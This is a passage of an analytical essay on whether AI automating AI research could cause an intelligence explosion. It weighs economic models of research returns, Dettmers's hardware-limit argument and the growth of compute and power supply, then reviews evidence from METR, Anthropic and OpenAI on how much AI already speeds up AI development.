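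| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With the lower gains and slower efficiency growth, the loop is about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range. With the higher figure for each, it is already strong enough, but this is less likely because the fourfold gain is self-reported and coding is only part of research. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing that much faster and efficiency isn't, the true returns are lower than in either column.

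Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's other reasons for doubt: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and AI progress shows no sign of speeding up. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. But they also find that AI progress *has* accelerated, which contradicts Naam. Finding out how much of that acceleration is due to AI would take measurements inside the laboratories.

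A loop that is too weak today may strengthen. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since GPT-1 and GPT-2 could not do research at all. An average over 16 points therefore probably understates the value of the next point. Naam's estimate describes the present reasonably well, but it is a much less reliable guide to 2028.

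### Why the models disagree

Chan and colleagues find an explosion consistent with the evidence mainly because they ask what would happen once AI does all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop while people still do much of the work. Under full automation, doubling efficiency doubles the automated workforce, so the last two of the three quantities multiply to 1 and only *r* matters. Someone could therefore accept that the loop is at half strength today and still expect an explosion after full automation.

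Tadepalli doesn't assume that full automation will ever arrive. The model separates improvements in AI's capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, from improvements in its efficiency, which is how much research it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Tadepalli separates them because older models treat all research labour as interchangeable, which would mean that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

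An explosion needs both kinds of progress. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same computing power more thinly across them. Each kind has its own version of *r*, and the lower of the two decides the outcome:

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
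| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency is only slightly above. Tadepalli ran many simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion. That figure is calculated assuming the model's structure is right, so it is not the overall probability of an explosion. One of the model's assumptions is that a given percentage improvement in the technology always shrinks the share of human-only tasks by the same percentage.

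The capability estimate relies on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such figures exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal results and 41 times longer than those in Google's.

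A constant gap would not change Tadepalli's result, which depends on the horizon's growth rate, not its length. Naam says the gap is widening, which would lower the estimate. But all else being equal, capability growth would have to be about 70 per cent slower to prevent an explosion. In 80 per cent of the simulations, efficiency is the weaker of the two.

The growth rate of software efficiency therefore matters more than anything else in Tadepalli's model, as it does in the table of loop strengths. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of this growth rate differ by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much computation their recent models needed, which could narrow the range.

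Even with better data on efficiency, the calculations by Tadepalli and by Chan and colleagues would leave out a possible bottleneck, because both assume that researchers never run short of computing power for their experiments. If more research labour can't make up for a shortage of experiments, the returns could be well below 1 however clever the researchers are.

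## Limits from computing power, chips and energy

Experiments run on chips, which need factories and electricity. In the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers argues that the physical limits of computing rule out runaway self-improvement. He blames Oxford philosophers and Bay Area enthusiasts for treating intelligence as abstract.

### Why Dettmers expects progress to stop

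Dettmers begins by noting that a chip has to bring pieces of information together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors have made combining them take very few resources, but the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, so memory has become the more demanding part. For example, a chip's second- and third-level caches, which are small stores of memory, use the same technology as the first-level cache but are slower because they are bigger and signals have to travel further.

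Dettmers says that a manufacturer could easily fit 10 exaflops (10^19 operations per second) on one chip, but that no memory could supply data fast enough to use them. He also thinks that the transformer is already close to the physical limit of efficiency in combining nearby and distant information, and that a better design could therefore gain little.

His next premise is that linear progress requires exponential resources. Machines and materials take up space and get in each other's way, and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. For years, AI companies had trouble seeing this because chips improved exponentially, so they could train exponentially larger models on budgets that grew much more slowly.

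Dettmers says graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and shorter number formats of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He thinks further changes to the formats would only trade one kind of efficiency for another. Improving how whole racks of chips work together can still bring gains, but he expects those to run out in 2026 or 2027. He therefore gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

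In his view, a superintelligence would be limited by the same chips and the same diminishing returns. It could fill gaps in what AI can do but wouldn't extend the frontier.

The premise about exponential resources isn't enough to support this conclusion, because a self-improving AI can still accelerate if the returns to research are high enough. Dettmers doesn't estimate those returns. He also says that two small Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have reached frontier performance without many resources. If they have, progress depends less on chips than his argument requires.

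### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, answered Dettmers within days. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but thinks AI is nowhere near them. Leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity, and running finished models often uses less than 10 per cent. Fu adds that models are a "lagging indicator", because those available in late 2025 were trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect what the largest clusters of new chips could do.

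Other evidence supports the claim about idle capacity. The Information reports that Elon Musk's xAI was using about 11 per cent of the potential of its roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that one large model trained 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers.

But a company can use up idle capacity only once. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would make the same chips five times as productive, but full utilisation is unlikely because, as Dettmers says, chips are often idle while they wait for data. 4-bit training is also the last item on his list of one-off features. Fu's reply shows that the limit is further away than Dettmers thinks, but it doesn't show that there is no limit.

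### The forecast against 2026

The claim about 2018 doesn't fit the data on chip prices. Epoch AI calculates that AI chip performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to the end of 2025. In the same data, Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, offers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 from 2020. Shorter number formats can't explain these gains, because Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as no gain.

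However, Epoch's figures describe peak performance, and Dettmers argues that memory can't keep up with that peak. Tests on real tasks would be a better check, but the most striking results come from Nvidia itself. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports Nvidia's claim that its new rack produces about 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation. A month later, Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, put the gain at up to 30 times for coding agents.

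Nvidia chose the tests, "up to" describes the best case, and both figures concern running models rather than training them. Even a tenth of the larger claim would be a threefold improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that GPUs no longer improve. However, these gains are for a whole rack, and Dettmers expected the last improvements to come at that level, so his forecast that they will end by 2027 could still be right. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, mentions rumours that a later rack design has slipped from 2027 to 2028, but one delay could just as easily result from ordinary engineering trouble.

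Scaling also continued through the first of Dettmers's two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models is still growing fivefold a year. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. In 2026, AI settled famous open problems in mathematics, which seems more like extending a frontier than filling gaps. Dettmers's second year runs until December 2027.

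Dettmers's argument about cost is stronger. Training compute grows fivefold a year, while the computing a dollar buys grows only about 1.5 times, so most of the growth has to come from higher spending. Epoch finds that training costs rise 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the successor to a $1 billion training run would cost $43 billion in three years and about $525 billion in five. Using the idle capacity Fu describes wouldn't change this much. A fivefold gain from it would equal about four years of improvement in chips' performance per dollar, but only one year's growth in training compute.

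However, the price of matching an existing level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Better chips can account for only a small part of that drop. Exponential spending therefore pays for new abilities at the frontier, which better software and other savings quickly make cheap.

### Why research needs experiments

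Cunningham and colleagues divide the compute used in AI research into compute for running AI agents, for experiments, and for training the final model, and point out that a shortage of any of the three could slow progress. To test an idea for a better training method, researchers often have to train several models of different sizes and compare them with models trained in the old way, and thinking faster doesn't shorten these experiments.

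Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and uses half of them to run AI researchers and half to run experiments. If the AI researchers become twice as efficient, the same number of them need only a quarter of the chips, which leaves three quarters for experiments, or 50 per cent more than before. Even if the researchers needed no chips, the laboratory could only double its experiments. To make much faster progress, the researchers would have to learn more from each experiment.

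Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. If *K* is the compute for research and *L* is the research labour, total research effort is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute and σ measures how easily labour can replace it. (Tadepalli's σ, by contrast, compared research tasks with one another.) When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, it can't, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort.

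Suppose that γ is one half, that both inputs start at 1, and that compute never grows. Adding labour then has these effects:

| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 1.998 |

In the middle column, the researchers use their extra time to design better experiments, drop weak ideas early and get more from old results. A thousand times as much labour produces 266 times the effort. In the last column, they still have to try most ideas on the machines. Effort never doubles, and nearly all the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in labour.

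### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of real companies. They gathered 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other.

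In their first model, σ was 2.58, so when researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and an intelligence explosion on existing hardware would depend on the returns to research.

Their second model counts experiments near the size of the largest current models instead of raw compute. If a company's research compute grows tenfold but the largest models also take ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. These experiments have become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. This model's estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

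Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1 and the supply of compute is fixed, an explosion could happen only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would set one off. They find this implausible, and the data showing that ideas are getting harder to find supports their view.

Both estimates are uncertain. The team had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be "badly wrong". The first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but in their theory the outcome depends on whether σ is above or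 below 1.

The answer may also change as AI improves. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the computing power that one full-sized experiment would need. A fixed advantage wouldn't remove the limit set by computing power, but the limit would keep rising if small experiments steadily became better at predicting the results of large ones.

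Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as equally good, so their data can't show whether cleverer researchers need fewer experiments. Dettmers's work suggests that cleverer researchers sometimes do. In a January 2026 post, he describes improving a small open model that could fix almost none of the software bugs in the SWE-bench test. He read records of how models worked and noticed that small ones kept miscopying the names of functions. A program that matched each garbled name to the nearest real one raised the success rate from 0 to 7 per cent. Repairing badly formed commands raised it to 14 per cent, and further fixes raised it to 24 per cent, almost level with the much larger GPT-4o at the time.

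Careful reading replaced a great deal of computing there. But Dettmers was catching up with models that already existed, and he could study what they did. Researchers at the frontier have no better model to learn from, so they probably have to rely more on experiments.

### How fast the supply is growing

If research needs more compute, its speed depends on how quickly companies can add it. Epoch AI tracks data center construction with satellite images and permits. Business Today (2026) reports the power estimate from Stanford University's AI Index. *The AI Infrastructure Buildout*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, adds up capital spending by the largest cloud companies.

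| Measure | Recent figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Growing 2.5 times a year | Epoch AI |
| Largest AI data centre (Colossus 2, Memphis) | Equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips | Epoch AI |
| Time to build a one-gigawatt data centre | About 2 years, with a range of 1 to 3.6 | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of AI computing worldwide | 29.6 gigawatts | Business Today |
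| Capital spending, 2025 | About $437 billion | Creative Strategies |
| Capital spending, 2026 (expected) | Over $700 billion | Creative Strategies |

Capital spending is growing by a factor of about 1.6 in 2026, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year. Together, these imply that computing power is growing by a factor of about 2.4, close to Epoch's figure for chip sales. The same calculation suggests a slowdown in 2027. Creative Strategies says that many Wall Street estimates for that year are above $850 billion. If spending came in at that level, it would have grown by a factor of only about 1.2, and computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.8 unless chips improved faster than they have recently. Analysts may be too cautious, and the spending also pays for buildings and networks.

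Frontier training compute can't grow fivefold a year forever while chip sales grow only 2.5-fold. The largest runs' share of the world's AI chips would double each year unless companies kept making the runs longer. If the largest run used 2 per cent of the chips today, its equivalent in five years would need 64 per cent.

Electricity may become scarce as well. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' power use to double by 2030, and use by AI-focused data centres to triple (*Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year for five years, it would increase almost a hundredfold. To do that on three times the electricity, hardware would have to double its work per watt every year. The agency also says that tighter supplies of gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and other computer parts limit how fast data centres can expand in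 the near term.

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects much faster construction. In October 2026 it counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and forecast that 50 gigawatts would be added in 2027 alone. It warned that the shortage could then shift from power to chips. It considers the additions for 2027 largely settled but those for 2028 less secure, and calls a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to the American build-out. Capacity under construction differs from electricity used, and projects can be delayed, but the two forecasts are so far apart that at least one probably needs revising.

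### A lower ceiling or a slower climb

Dettmers argues that there are limits both on how capable AI can become and on how fast it can get there. If research effort is strictly proportional to compute, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, research effort can grow no faster than that. This would rule out an intelligence explosion, because every gain would require more hardware. But research effort would still be almost a hundred times greater after five years, and AI could go far beyond human ability at this pace. A compute bottleneck is therefore a much stronger reason to expect gradual progress than to expect progress to stop.

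Dettmers uses the human brain to argue for an upper limit on ability. He says that a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to support two larger brains, so human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, and that digital computing is close to a similar one. But the boundary on human brains comes from food and digestion. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre has enough power for 50 million brains. Today's chips are far less efficient than brains at many tasks, but the brain shows that physics allows human-level thought on very little energy. The limit on human brains is no reason to expect the limit for machines to be near the human level.

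Software could also improve while new data centres are being built. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, the rate that Chan and colleagues start from, it would grow about 40-fold in that time without any new chips. Whether it could keep doubling without extra experiments depends on σ. If it could, AI might advance a great deal before the next data centre opened, and slow construction would offer little protection. Otherwise, the time it takes to build data centres and make chips would set the pace of AI progress, whether humans or AI systems did the research.

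### AI that improves its own hardware

AI can help increase the supply of compute by helping people make chips, use them better and run data centres. The quickest gains probably come from software. Fu says on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) that agents have already crossed a threshold in writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that tell a chip how to carry out each calculation. Better kernels take effect as soon as a company installs them, and there is plenty of room for improvement because chips run at 11 to 20 per cent of their potential.

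The measured gains are modest so far. AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent, according to Whitfill and Wu. Matching the 49 per cent annual gain from buying newer chips would take about 40 such improvements a year. AlphaEvolve's result dates from 2025, and AI has become much more capable since. But even an AI that wrote perfect kernels would use up the chips' idle capacity after a gain of five to nine times.

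Designing better chips could raise that limit, though much more slowly. Suppose a new chip takes three years, one for design and two for testing, manufacturing and installation. If AI cut the design work to a month, the chip would arrive after 25 months instead of 36. New generations would arrive about 1.4 times as fast, and any further speed-up would have to come from faster testing, manufacturing and installation.

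Dettmers goes further and says that a superintelligence would not accelerate the development, manufacturing or testing of new memory at all. That seems too strong, because engineers do much of this work on computers, where AI can help with designs and simulations. He is right that the physical steps would remain. Some delays have little to do with engineering skill. SemiAnalysis reports that one data centre planned for Oracle has slipped to 2029 because the site lacks a gas pipeline and faces burdensome regulation.

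## What AI now does in AI research

From February to June 2025, METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon data, ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. If AI couldn't speed up ordinary programming, it was hard to see how it could be speeding up AI development.

METR has struggled to update that measurement. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These are probably the people who gain most from it, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some developers now ran several agents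 at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. An hour spent supervising three agents on three tasks could count as an hour per task or as 20 minutes.

Becker and colleagues therefore consider the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI helps. The best evidence now comes from inside the AI companies. It bears much more directly on self-improvement, but these companies have products and shares to sell.

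### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The assessment's main finding, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), is that Anthropic develops its AI about twice as quickly as it did a year earlier.

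METR's actual claim is narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks. The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic made roughly two years of its earlier progress in one year. The estimate varies a good deal with the method:

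| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, and possibly as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing their scores would be misleading.

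The estimate also depends on which of Anthropic's models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026, with the old pace before and after it. Adding recent models that Anthropic had used only internally raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump a poorer explanation.

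METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Its central estimate is that Anthropic's progress is 90 per cent faster than before, so AI would account for about 70 percentage points of the increase and other changes for about 20. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. It reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" there.

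Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most important finding for weighing the case against an intelligence explosion, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

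The assessment's independence has also come into question. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it a report "commissioned by Anthropic" and points out that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions.

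If anything, Anthropic was more cautious in public than METR. In August, it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, using figures from the private version of the document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

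Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight possible growth curves against public data on four measures of AI ability. Progress had sped up on three of them: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon, and a combination of mathematics tests. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained their models hardest. The paper found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and might have missed a change.

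### What researchers hand over

METR's index measures the finished models, while OpenAI has published data on the research work itself, including how often agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) puts the unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours at 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

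Unaided success matters because research consists of many tasks in a row. Suppose a project needs five tasks of this length, each dependent on the one before and equally likely to succeed. An agent that succeeds at 23 per cent of tasks would get through all five without help about once in 1,600 attempts, and one that succeeds at 46 per cent would do so about once in 50. Doubling the success rate makes the whole chain 32 times as likely to work, but a person still has to step in nearly every time.

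AI agents' success rates vary greatly by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and those choices may have changed between March and October. If researchers learned which tasks agents couldn't do and stopped delegating them, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If researchers delegated harder tasks of the same length, the rate would understate the improvement. Earlier data from OpenAI suggest that the second effect is real. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), from September, describes researchers delegating longer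 and higher-level tasks as the year went on. That doesn't rule out the first effect, and success rates on a fixed set of tasks would better show whether the agents improved.

The September data also show that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. But agents have taken over some work that used to slow people down. Several OpenAI teams ran office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them.

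OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily. In mid-August, their agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At list prices, the median researcher's usage cost more than $600 a day then and about $2,400 a day in October. Udinmwen puts the figure for the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. But these figures measure only the inputs to research. The number of experiments per researcher has also reached a record, though OpenAI notes that its computing power grew over the same period.

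An incident in August hints at how scarce that computing power is. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other experiments quickly took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for them, as one would expect if experiments are a bottleneck, which Whitfill and Wu's second model implies.

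As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase. Before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

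The eightfold increase in code is still informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The gain in research could be much smaller than the gain in code. For example, if research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles output. If it is proportional to the square root, output rises 2.8 times. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is hard to verify.

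Staff surveys give higher figures but are weaker evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked Anthropic to publish the wording of the question and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

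Anthropic's controlled tests are easier to interpret. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster. But every model and the human started from the same code, so comparing their results is fair.

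In a more ambitious project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they managed to close:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's score on its own and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a result of 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, or roughly $22 an hour.

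The agents did more than follow instructions, since they designed every experiment themselves. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents had far more working hours than the two researchers. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Gains on small models that shrink at full scale are a familiar problem in AI research. In this case, the agents had solved the problem they were given more fully than the more important one of getting the same result at full scale.

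Faster work has already created bottlenecks at Anthropic. Claude was writing so much of the new code that engineers' review of it became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. In response, Anthropic introduced an automated reviewer, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The company also has far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, so it increasingly needs people who can judge which are worthwhile.

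### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in it, and many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected it to be harder to automate than running experiments.

Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of research taste. It searched work sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn while investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw only what had happened up to that point and suggested the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of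 the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

Because Anthropic selected moments when the person had chosen badly, these results don't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The company also tried 127 moments when the person's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If *b* is the share of a researcher's decisions that are wrong turns, and these two rates apply to all decisions, the model would make the better choice in

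0.64*b* + 0.20(1 − *b*)

of cases. If one decision in five is a wrong turn, that is 29 per cent. The model would come out ahead overall only if about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were wrong turns. Real decisions are mostly neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that in spring 2026 Claude was more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement.

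AI agents have done worse in tests on whole research projects. Salvaggio describes an experiment from summer 2026 in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents could build the software they needed but did badly at almost everything else. They used feedback poorly and kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed.

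In a passage Salvaggio quotes, the researchers who ran the experiment conclude that agents can't "hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses". Hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. The researchers say agents also can't use it to decide what evidence would settle a question or to recognise when to start again. The grading may partly explain the contrast with Anthropic's result, since people judged these projects and a copy of Claude judged the next steps.

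Chollet's situated view offers one explanation for these weaknesses. An experienced researcher knows why a colleague's similar idea failed last year, which measurements are unreliable, and what the rest of the team is about to try. This knowledge depends on the workplace as much as on any one brain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports this explanation. In it, METR explains that an eight-hour time horizon is closer to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in eight hours than to what an established professional could do. Like AI models, new employees and contractors lack the established professional's knowledge of the workplace.

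New employees pick up a workplace's context in months, and much of that context is in code, messages and records of old experiments, which an AI agent can read. In Liu's small text worlds, agents that received the full record of earlier attempts did as well as an agent that had experienced them. Some workplace knowledge is never written down, and an agent would have to acquire it by working there and remembering. That is a real obstacle for today's agents, but it is a problem of memory and access, which engineers can work on.

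None of the failures seems to result from lacking a body. Monitoring a training run and writing inference code are both done entirely on computers, yet agents are three times as successful at one as at the other. The speed of improvement is also evidence against a fixed limit. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. The rates in Anthropic's next-step test and OpenAI's delegated tasks also rose within months. If judgment depended on decades of life in a human culture, it would be odd for it to improve with each new model.

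The remaining weaknesses therefore look more like skills that AI is still learning, more slowly where feedback is scarce. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems with automatic checks. They have far fewer examples of choosing a research direction, and it can take a year to find out whether a choice was good. This fits Chollet's later argument about practice and checkable feedback better than his octopus example. Scarce feedback doesn't explain every weakness, though. Agents still mostly fail at writing inference code, even though its speed is easy to check. The code may be too complicated for them or require knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

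Anthropic argues that AI might not need good taste to keep speeding up research, because ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company estimates that setting directions makes up less than 10 per cent of the work. If the share is 5 per cent, Amdahl's law still allows research to become up to 20 times faster. However, this calculation treats direction-setting as one task among many, when a poor choice of direction can waste all the work that follows. Faster agents can also waste more computing power on the wrong experiment.

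### Cotra's extrapolation

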